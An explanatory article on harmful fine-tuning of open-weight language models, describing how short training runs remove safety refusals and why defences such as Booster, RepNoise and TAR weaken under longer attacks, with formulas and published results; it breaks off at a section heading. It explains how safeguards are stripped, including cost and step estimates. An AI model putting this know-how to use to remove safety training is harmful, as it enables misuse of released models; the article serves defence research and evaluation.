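# Why defences against harmful fine-tuning weaken when the attacker trains for longer

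## Fine-tuning attacks on released models and how defences are tested

Harmful fine-tuning, which some papers call malicious fine-tuning, is the further training of a released AI model on harmful examples so that it complies with requests its developer had taught it to refuse. It mostly concerns open-weight models, which are language models, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Developers normally give these models safety training before publishing them, but anyone who has the parameters can undo its effects by training the model further.

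Researchers have proposed dozens of defences in the past few years. In many of them, the defender simulates a small or short attack before releasing the model and adjusts the model until it withstands that attack. But the real attacker chooses how long to train, and most of the evidence so far suggests that protection built against a short attack does not survive a long one.

### What fine-tuning does to a model's weights

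A language model contains billions of numbers, its weights, which determine how probable the model makes each possible next word. Training changes the weights by gradient descent. The starting point is a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a set of example texts. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The training program then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a step:

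$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Optimisers used in practice refine this rule but keep its logic. A step normally uses only a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 9,000 examples and batches of eight, an epoch takes 1,125 steps.

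Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. In an attack, each example pairs a harmful request with an answer that fulfils it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as finding the weight change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

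where $u_i$ is the user's request, $s_i$ the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and $a_i$ the target answer. The model's average prediction error on harmful answers is the harmful loss, and the attacker tries to lower it. There is nothing exotic in the formula. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products minimises the same sum over different examples.

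Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. Attackers can train fewer parameters and use less memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. The change to a weight matrix takes the form $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so their product is full-sized but has few independent numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical dimensions of 4,096 rows and columns for the weight matrix and a rank (the narrow dimension of $B$ and $A$) of 8. With these dimensions, there are 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers to train, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3 and a threefold cut in memory.

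### How little training it takes

In an early study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples for five epochs. All ten fitted into one batch, so the attack took only five training steps. The share of test requests that received a maximally harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 50%, and to 80% with 100 examples. The same ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the fine-tuning. Harmless data also raised Llama's rate, to 16.1% after one epoch on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions.

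Their explanation was that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. That fits with other evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase on general text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training. If the model still has the knowledge behind a harmful answer, the attacker only has to make it more likely to give one.

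Those models date from 2023, and safety training has changed a good deal since, but attacks have not become harder. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method, GRP-Obliteration, that removes safety training with a single unlabelled prompt and leaves the model useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, five of which had a published defence built in. They searched over 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. In its worst case, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Size did not seem to help, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 reached 0.93 in a preliminary run with 64 harmful examples.

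This also happens outside laboratories. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were tagged as lacking safeguards. Fine-tuning did not produce all of them, since one tag, "abliterated", refers to a technique that directly deletes the model's internal signal for refusal.

### What the attacker controls

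A threat model sets out what an attacker wants and can do. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes one for open weights, in which the defender acts once, before release. The attacker then sees the finished weights and chooses the data, training objective, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. Training the defence for longer gives the defender no lasting advantage, because the attacker chooses last.

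The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so the attack fails if the model answers everything in gibberish. A defence can therefore work in two ways. Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it, but try to make that learning ruin the model's general ability.

A fine-tuning service is much easier to defend than a released model, because the provider keeps the weights and runs the training on examples the customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through such a service, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs. The provider can also screen the uploaded data, although OpenAI's screening at the time caught none of their 100 harmful examples. It can also mix in its own safety examples. When Qi and colleagues added 100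 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, the rate of maximally harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23%. After training, the provider can still test the model, filter its outputs, or shut it down.

Casper and colleagues note that once a model's weights are public, users can switch off any filter that ships with it, and no one can recall the copies. They give the example of OpenAI, which in April 2025 withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

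Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act during safety training before release, during the customer's fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. Only defences built in before release can protect open weights, since someone intent on misuse is unlikely to run the other two kinds voluntarily. Some published methods combine a pre-release part with a part that needs the provider's cooperation, and a good result for the combination is little evidence of how well the pre-release part works alone.

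### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

If a release cannot be undone, the developer has to find out beforehand what an attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. The company then attacked its own model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

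A further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance was enough to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused, but cybersecurity scores hardly changed.

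The attacked model was less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, which was below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability. For biology, that threshold means meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological threat. The attacked gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models, and the true gap was probably smaller because the team had not attacked those models in the same way. OpenAI released the weights after these tests.

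This result is reassuring only because the model's capabilities were so limited in August 2025. Its safety training failed immediately, so the same test on a more capable model could give a very different result. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High threshold, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, including ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

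### How researchers score a defence

To test a defence, researchers fine-tune the defended model on harmful examples and then give it other harmful requests. A judge, usually another language model, grades the answers. The simplest summary is the attack success rate, the share of requests that the attacked model fulfils. Graded scores give more information. The judge in the 2023 experiments marked answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rates above count only the 5s. StrongREJECT, the scale used for the *TamperBench* figures, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is. A vague half-answer therefore earns partial credit, and a score of 0.5 does not mean that the attack succeeded on half of the requests.

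Harmful loss takes less compute to measure than any of these, and many defences use it in training. It is a weaker guide to the outcome because it measures how well the model predicts one set of harmful answers, and a model can get better at that while getting worse at everything else.

So researchers also have to measure capability, usually with multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. When Hossain and colleagues chose the settings for full-parameter fine-tuning to maximise harmfulness alone, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on their capability test fell from 59% to 18%. The model scored high on harmfulness but might have been of little practical help to anyone. Their main results therefore count only attacks that lowered the model's capability score by at most 10% of its original value.

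A fair test also requires running the same attack on the same model without the defence, as a reference. If the defended model ends at 0.5 and the reference at 0.52, the defence has achieved almost nothing, even if 0.5 sounds moderate.

### Attack budget and defence horizon

All these scores depend on when the tester stops the attack. The attack budget is how much training the attacker does, measured in steps, epochs or tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The defence horizon is the number of attack steps the defender simulates while building the defence, which may be as few as one. Some defences simulate no attack and so have no horizon, but they too rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Zloczower and colleagues trace fifteen defences to four kinds of training objective, all of which share this weakness.

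If a defended model still refuses nearly everything after 200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, its harmfulness may stay flat for the next 10,000 steps or rise sharply at step 300. A single measurement cannot distinguish between these cases, so anyone choosing a defence would want a plot of harmfulness and capability against the amount of attacker training. The same problem arose earlier in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. In a 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues advised testers to check that doubling the number of attack iterations does not raise the success rate, because almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 iterations can also run 1,000.

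A defence that is guaranteed only up to a certain attack budget can still be worth having. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares such defences to burglar-proof safes, some of which are certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A defence could similarly be labelled with the attack budget it withstands. However, a burglar who takes longer is more likely to be caught, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep training without that risk. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they leave open whether harmful training data is hard enough to obtain to slow attackers down.

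Papers that propose defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best results hold for several hundred steps. *TamperBench*, for example, tuned Booster, a defence that simulates one attack step, against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after this attack was 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with it. Under the full-strength attack, no version of the defence tested kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82.

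That collapse cannot be attributed to duration alone, because the strong attack also used much more harmful data. Other settings matter too. Qi and colleagues reran the published tests of two defences, RepNoise and TAR, and found that changing the random seed for the fine-tuning could be enough to break either of them. More training does not always help the attacker, because a model that overfits a small data set can lose the ability to give useful answers of any kind. To isolate the effect of duration, a tester has to hold everything else fixed and measure repeatedly during training. Zloczower and colleagues do this by training on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and recording harmfulness and capability at 21 points.

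## Why resisting the first steps does not ensure resisting later ones

Zloczower and colleagues had reason to expect most defences to fail before they ran those 3,375 steps. To train a model against an attack, the defender has to specify the attack, and the specification always has limits, such as a maximum size of weight change or a simulated attack of 50 steps. After release, nothing keeps the attacker within those limits. The attacker downloads the weights without the loss function used to train them, and chooses the attack budget after the defender has finished training. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that enough training will move the model out of the region the defender prepared, beyond which the protection no longer holds.

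This would explain how a defence can pass a test done in good faith and still fail in use. But the argument is incomplete, because it doesn't establish what the attacker would find outside that region.

### Four ways to specify the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. The defences look very different, but four formulas cover them all. Each formula adds something to an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_s$ measures how badly the model predicts refusals of harmful requests and $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how badly it does on ordinary tasks.

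The most common formula trains for robustness to a bounded perturbation:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a disturbance, $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the defender allows for, and $\lambda$ scales the extra capability term. Training searches for the most damaging disturbance in $\Delta$ and then lowers the loss under it. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. T-Vaccine disturbs only some layers, favouring those with the largest harmful gradients. VAA and SAM-unlearning disturb the weights instead, and VAA also concentrates on the safety examples that the model forgets most readily in a trial attack. AntiDote uses a second network that learns to generate hostile LoRA patches. LoX extends the weight change produced by safety training along its main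 directions, without any training of its own. The formula has no term for disturbances outside $\Delta$, and the attacker's total weight change can keep growing. A limit on distance can therefore be converted into a limit on steps if one knows how far each step moves the weights.

A defender can also try to remove the information that an attack would exploit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

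$\mathcal{L}_h$ is the harmful loss, and the minus sign means that the defender's training increases it. $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations that the harmful examples $\mathcal{D}_h$ produce, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms. RepNoise, for instance, pushes these activations towards random noise, so that they contain less structure useful for harmful fine-tuning. But it can only do this to the activations the model has during the defender's training, and an attacker's training may create new ones.

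Look-ahead defences simulate the attack itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

The simulated attack, or inner loop, turns the current weights $\theta$ into attacked weights $\theta'$. The penalty $R$ is high if the attacked model has a property the defender doesn't want, and the defender's update, or outer loop, changes $\theta$ to lower $R$. Booster and Antibody simulate one step, while MLAC and TAR simulate several. These four penalise an attack that makes progress or a model that stops refusing. CTRAP also simulates one step but penalises the attacked model for remaining useful on ordinary dialogue, so the same formula covers both anchoring and self-destruction.

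The remaining formula couples harmful to benign behaviour without simulating an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_c, \mathcal{D}_h) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of ordinary examples. SEAM uses this term to make the harmful and capability gradients point in opposite directions. To see why that should hurt an attacker, consider what one harmful step of size $\eta$ does to capability loss:

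$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_h) \approx \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_c \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_h$$

If the gradients oppose each other, their product is negative and capability loss rises. But the approximation holds only near the current weights, and both gradients change as the weights move. SDD creates the link through its data, by training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Undoing this training is meant to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

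Twelve of the fifteen defences mainly aim at anchoring and three at self-destruction:

| What the formula does | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Withstands bounded perturbations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Removes harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) | |
| Simulates an attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, KT-IPA (in part) | CTRAP |
| Couples harmful to benign behaviour | | SEAM, SDD |

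The categories overlap. KT-IPA first scrambles activations and then trains against simulated attacks, so it belongs in two rows. AntiDote could also go in the row for simulated attacks, since a generated hostile patch is one kind, and Zloczower and colleagues discuss AntiDote under both headings.

### A plateau in one dimension

An invented example shows how a short test can mislead. Suppose a model has a single weight $x$, and its harmful loss is

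$$h(x) = \frac{4}{1 + e^{2(x-3)}}$$

The loss curve is almost flat around $x = 0$, drops steeply around $x = 3$ and then levels off near zero. The defender releases the model at $x = 0$, where the loss is 3.9901, and the attacker runs gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Attack steps | Harmful loss | Fall since release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9899 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 3.9877 | 0.0024 |
| 50 | 3.815 | 0.175 |
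| 54 | 2.239 | 1.751 |
| 55 | 0.602 | 3.389 |
| 60 | 0.078 | 3.912 |

A defender who simulated one step of the attack would see the harmful loss fall by about 0.005% and conclude that the attack was failing. After ten steps, the loss would still have fallen by only 0.06%. A defender who simulated 50 steps would see a fall of 4.4% and might well consider the defence a success, but five steps later the attacker would have reduced the loss by 85%.

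The defender who tested only one step could not have known that the attack would speed up. If a second model's harmful loss fell in a straight line from the same starting value and with the same initial slope, it would also fall by 0.0002 on the first step, but the attacker would need more than 10,000 steps to halve it. The defender who tested 50 steps could have noticed the attack speeding up, because by then the slope is about 18 times as steep as at release, but only if they looked at the loss throughout those steps and not just at the end.

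If the attacker doubles the learning rate, the sudden drop comes after roughly half as many steps, so a horizon of 50 steps is meaningful only when the learning rate is specified.

Zloczower and colleagues offer a plateau of this kind as one possible mechanism and do not claim that every anchoring defence creates one. But some defenders create one on purpose. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, present a defence called BECON, which is not among the fifteen. It moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers harmful loss fastest and penalises the resulting fall, which is approximately

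$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h(\theta') \approx \rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\rVert$$

The right-hand side is the slope at the released weights multiplied by the distance. A defender who makes this product small has reduced the slope at those weights, but has not constrained it further away.

Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B defended with BECON on harmful data alone for up to 100 epochs. A moderation model flagged 1% of its answers as harmful after five epochs, 3% after ten, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. With RepNoise, the share of harmful answers stayed between 13% and 16% for the first 20 epochs, then reached 43% by epoch 50 and 56% by epoch 100. A tenfold increase in the learning rate also broke both defences, raising the share from 1% to 48% with BECON and from 13% to 55% with RepNoise. The comparison includes no undefended model, so it does not show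 how much of the early resistance came from the defences. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

### Why the defender cannot out-train the attacker

Simulating longer attacks may well improve a defence, but the attacker can still train for longer than the defender simulated, because the defender has to finish first. In the invented example, a defender could delay the steep drop from step 55 to step 500. The attacker could then train for 600 steps.

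A look-ahead defender also needs far more computation than the attacker, because it repeats the simulated attack for each update of the model, whereas the attacker carries out the attack once. If a defender makes 1,000 updates and simulates 50 attack steps for each, it runs 50,000 attack steps, yet the attacker passes the horizon on step 51. Covering all 3,375 steps of the three-epoch attack in the same way would take almost 3.4 million simulated steps. Other attackers may not need to train at all, since anyone who succeeds can upload the resulting model for others to download.

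Researchers had already met this problem of heavy computation in meta-optimisation, which uses one training process to tune the settings of another. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that the outer process may need thousands of updates, each requiring a complete run of the inner process. The standard way of computing the outer gradient also stores the network's weights at every inner step, which takes a lot of memory. Researchers therefore tune on runs of perhaps 100 steps and hope that the settings will work for much longer ones.

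Wu and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule that works best over a short training run can do badly over a long one. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they searched for the schedule that gave the lowest loss after 100 steps, and then for the one that gave the lowest loss after 20,000. When they trained the network for 20,000 steps with each schedule, the one tuned on 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times higher. This happens because a network's loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others. A low learning rate quickly reduces the random jumping in the sharp directions, which lowers the loss straight away, but it makes progress along the gentle directions very slow. Tuning over a short horizon therefore favours low learning rates even though they slow later progress, an effect the researchers call short-horizon bias.

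The parallel with defences is suggestive but inexact, because Wu and colleagues tuned a training process to succeed, while a defender tunes a model so that someone else's training fails. In both cases, an outer loop optimises the result at the end of the simulation, and a change that helps there may be useless or harmful later. Short horizons do not always fail, however. In a simplified mathematical model of training, Wu and colleagues found that choosing the best learning rate one step at a time was optimal if the gradients had no random noise, or if the loss curved equally in all directions. Neither condition holds in most neural network training.

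### Whether protection must fail eventually

The finite-attacker argument shows that protection is not guaranteed to last. Proving that it must eventually fail would also require showing that training can reach weights that make the model both harmful and useful, outside the region the defender prepared.

In one idealised case, it certainly can. Suppose the harmful loss is shaped like a bowl (mathematicians call such a function strongly convex). With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then obeys a textbook bound from which Nguyen and colleagues begin their analysis:

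$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps and $\theta^*$ is the bottom of the bowl. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. A defender can try to slow the attacker by raising $\kappa$, which BECON also attempts. But for any finite $\kappa$, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so in a bowl the defender can only delay the attacker. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the squared distance to the bottom is below 0.005% of its initial value after 10,000 steps.

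Because a language model's loss is non-convex, a defender could in principle leave the model in a local minimum where harmful loss is high and every small step raises it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, think this approach is unpromising, citing theoretical work suggesting that such minima are rare in deep networks and that finding one is computationally intractable. Even if a defender found one, an attacker could escape it by adding random noise to the updates. They also doubt that a defender can move the model far from the weights an attacker wants, because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. These general results about neural networks make permanent resistance look unlikely but do not prove it impossible.

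A defence trained against short attacks could also resist longer ones. If the training removed something that every harmful fine-tuning run depends on, a longer run would have to rebuild it, which might take an impractical amount of data. There is some evidence that protection partly carries over, since TAR held out in its developers' tests against attacks much longer than the 64 steps they simulated during training. However, Zloczower and colleagues attacked defended models for three epochs in 72 runs, and every run left the model more harmful than at release, although the increase was sometimes small. How long protection lasts therefore has to be tested for each defence.

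### What a delay is worth

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, proposed separate standards for defences that hold for good and defences that only make the attack expensive. The defender first sets a threshold $\phi$ for acceptable harmfulness, ideally the level of the original safety-trained model before any attack. If $f(\theta_t)$ is the model's measured harmfulness after $t$ attack steps, strong resistance means that

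$$f(\theta_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

so no attack budget is large enough. Weak resistance allows the model to cross the threshold eventually, and the defender tries to make the number of steps before that happens as large as possible. If a harmful loss below 2 counts as crossing in the invented example, the model there has weak resistance of 54 steps and no strong resistance.

No experiment of finite length can establish strong resistance. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues think that establishing it will require a theoretical proof, or cryptographic methods that stop anyone from changing the weights without authorisation. Such methods would enforce a restriction that released weights otherwise lack, but they would also make the model much less open.

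In a small demonstration, they trained Llama-2-7b-chat to resist an attack with 300 harmful examples. After 75 attack steps, its average harmfulness was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before the attack. They wrote that this result established neither strong nor weak resistance, and that only much longer runs could show when the defence would break. The low score also did not show that the model was still refusing, because by step 75 it was producing strings of disconnected words.

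Weak resistance may be enough, depending on whom the defender wants to stop. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security regime with motivated attackers. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data may weaken the safety training by accident. It will not keep training until the safeguards break, so a few hundred steps of extra resistance could help it a good deal.

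For a motivated attacker, the delay has to be expensive. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) gives a formula that makes the trade-off explicit. The paper is about defending models against abliteration, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. It treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The attacker picks the attack $a$ that maximises

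$$u_A(\theta, a) = A(\theta, a) - \lambda\,[\tau - U(\theta, a)]_+ - c(a)$$

$A$ is the attack success rate, $U$ is the capability of the attacked model, $\tau$ is the capability the attacker needs, and $c(a)$ is the cost of the attack. The bracketed term is nonzero only when $U$ is below $\tau$, so capability above $\tau$ gives the attacker no further benefit. Anchoring is meant to keep $A$ low, and self-destruction is meant to keep $U$ low. Weak resistance raises $c(a)$, but the attacker can still achieve a high $A$ and a high $U$.

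At present, $c$ is very low. If a few thousand steps cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues say they may, a defence that multiplied the necessary training by 100 would raise the price to thousands of dollars. This might deter a casual user, but hardly an attacker with the multi-million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed in its own tests. Further resistance also stops being useful once breaking the defence costs more than training a comparable model from scratch or attacking an equally capable model with weaker protection.

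### Checking whether more steps help

For adversarial examples, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends plotting attack success against the number of iterations, in addition to its doubling check. If the curve has not levelled off, the tester stopped too early. Strong attacks on standard image classifiers usually settle within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but the paper mentions cases that needed a million.

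Doubling the number of steps would expose many weak evaluations, but it can fail when the attack is on a plateau. A tester who ran the invented attack for 25 steps and then for 50 would find the loss above 2 both times and might report that extra training had not helped. Carlini and colleagues say only that passing the check makes the chosen number of iterations "probably sufficient". For harmful fine-tuning, it makes sense to double several times and watch the loss as well as the success rate, since the loss in this example fell about 19 times as far in 50 steps as in 25.

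Testers of image classifiers normally limit how much the attacker may alter the image, so an attack can reach the limit without succeeding. An attacker who holds a model's weights has no such limit. Carlini and colleagues advise testers who study unlimited attacks on images to report how much distortion the attack needs, because its success rate should eventually reach 100%. The corresponding figure for harmful fine-tuning is the number of steps at which the model crosses the harmfulness threshold while still capable. If that never happens, the figure is the length of the longest attack tried.

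## Booster: training against a single simulated attack step

Booster has a defence horizon of one step, the shortest possible for a look-ahead defence. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed it for fine-tuning services, but all of its training happens before the customer's fine-tuning begins, so a developer could also apply it to an open-weight model.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone, and separately on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The harmful examples quickly lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including answers outside the training data, and the model began to comply with harmful requests. SST2 slightly raised that loss and barely changed the model's answers. The researchers concluded that gradient steps on harmful data cause the damage, and they designed Booster to reduce the effect of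 each step.

### The penalty on one step

Booster minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h(\theta - \alpha u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\rVert}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the refusal part of the alignment loss. The vector $u$ has length one, so the simulated step always moves the weights by a distance $\alpha$, which is 0.1 by default. The bracket is the resulting fall in harmful loss, and $\lambda$, normally 5, sets how heavily the defender penalises it.

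A Taylor expansion shows what this penalty controls. For a small step,

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta - \alpha u) \approx \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \alpha\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\rVert + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,u^\top H u$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The bracket is therefore approximately

$$\alpha\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,u^\top H u$$

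To first order, Booster therefore penalises the length of the harmful gradient at the released weights and, like BECON, does not constrain the gradients at later steps. Only the second-order term includes curvature, and only along the direction of the simulated step. Its coefficient is 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the first-order term.

In the invented example with a single weight, the penalty at $x = 0$ would be 0.0022, of which 0.0020 comes from the slope, so training would have almost nothing left to reduce. But at $x = 3$, which is 30 times the length of the simulated step away, the slope is about 100 times as steep as at $x = 0$.

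A real attacker may soon move the weights further than the simulated step does. In its early steps, AdamW, the optimiser in the paper's test attacks, changes each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate, here 0.00001. If rank-32 LoRA adapts two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, it trains about 16.8 million parameters, and a single step can move the weights a distance of about 0.04. By this rough estimate, three steps could cover the length of the simulated step.

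The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Huang and colleagues therefore update the model along

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \lambda\left[\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta - \alpha u)\right]$$

This loses little, because the difference in the bracket is approximately $\alpha H u$, the gradient of $\alpha\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\rVert$. Each update needs three gradients instead of one, and safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

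The team first tried to raise the harmful loss after the simulated step, but the model collapsed and repeated a single word for every prompt. Booster instead penalises only the fall in harmful loss, whatever its level. As a side effect, it raised the model's harmful loss only from 1.58 to 1.74, whereas ordinary safety training raised it to 3.92. A model defended with Booster therefore starts the attack much better at predicting harmful answers than an undefended one, although it still refuses harmful requests. During a 2,000-step attack, the undefended model's harmful loss fell steeply and ended well below Booster's.

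### The original tests

In the standard test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 900 SST2 examples and 100 harmful ones for 20 epochs in batches of ten, or 2,000 steps. They compared a model defended with Booster to an undefended model that had received ordinary safety training on the same refusals. After fine-tuning, a moderation model flagged 33.7% of the undefended model's answers to harmful requests and 8.3% of the defended model's. Booster also lowered the share from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B.

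None of their tests varied only the number of epochs. In the closest one, on Llama-2-7B, they always trained for 20 epochs but varied the number of training examples, which also changed the number of steps. A tenth of the examples were harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers flagged as harmful.

| Examples | Attack steps | Undefended | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
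| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster does best in every row, but the model defended with it is as harmful after 4,000 steps as the undefended model is after 2,000. The other rows are also consistent with the defended model taking roughly twice as many steps to become equally harmful. Longer training may not explain all of the rise in harmfulness, since the longer attacks also contained more distinct harmful examples, with 50 in the first row and 250 in the last.

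Booster's advantage was smallest in the paper's longest attack, which used AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and trained for 100 epochs on 700 examples, or 7,000 steps. The moderation model flagged 36.7% of answers with Booster and 40.7% without it. The task differed as well as the duration, so this is only weak evidence that longer training reduces Booster's advantage.

Simulating one larger step to extend the horizon failed badly. With $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, the moderation model flagged 72.4% of answers, compared with 31.8% with no simulated step. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large step makes training unstable and doesn't resemble anything an attacker would do. The simulation worked with as few as 50 harmful examples, but not with 20.

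Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, point out another weakness in the original results. The harmful data sets used there and in earlier work overlap, so some of the same material can appear in the defence, the attack and the evaluation. They repeated the SST2 test with separate sets and twice the share of harmful data. Booster still reduced the share of flagged answers from 36.3% to 14.3%, so its early protection doesn't depend on the overlap.

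### The same attack for 20, 50 and 100 epochs

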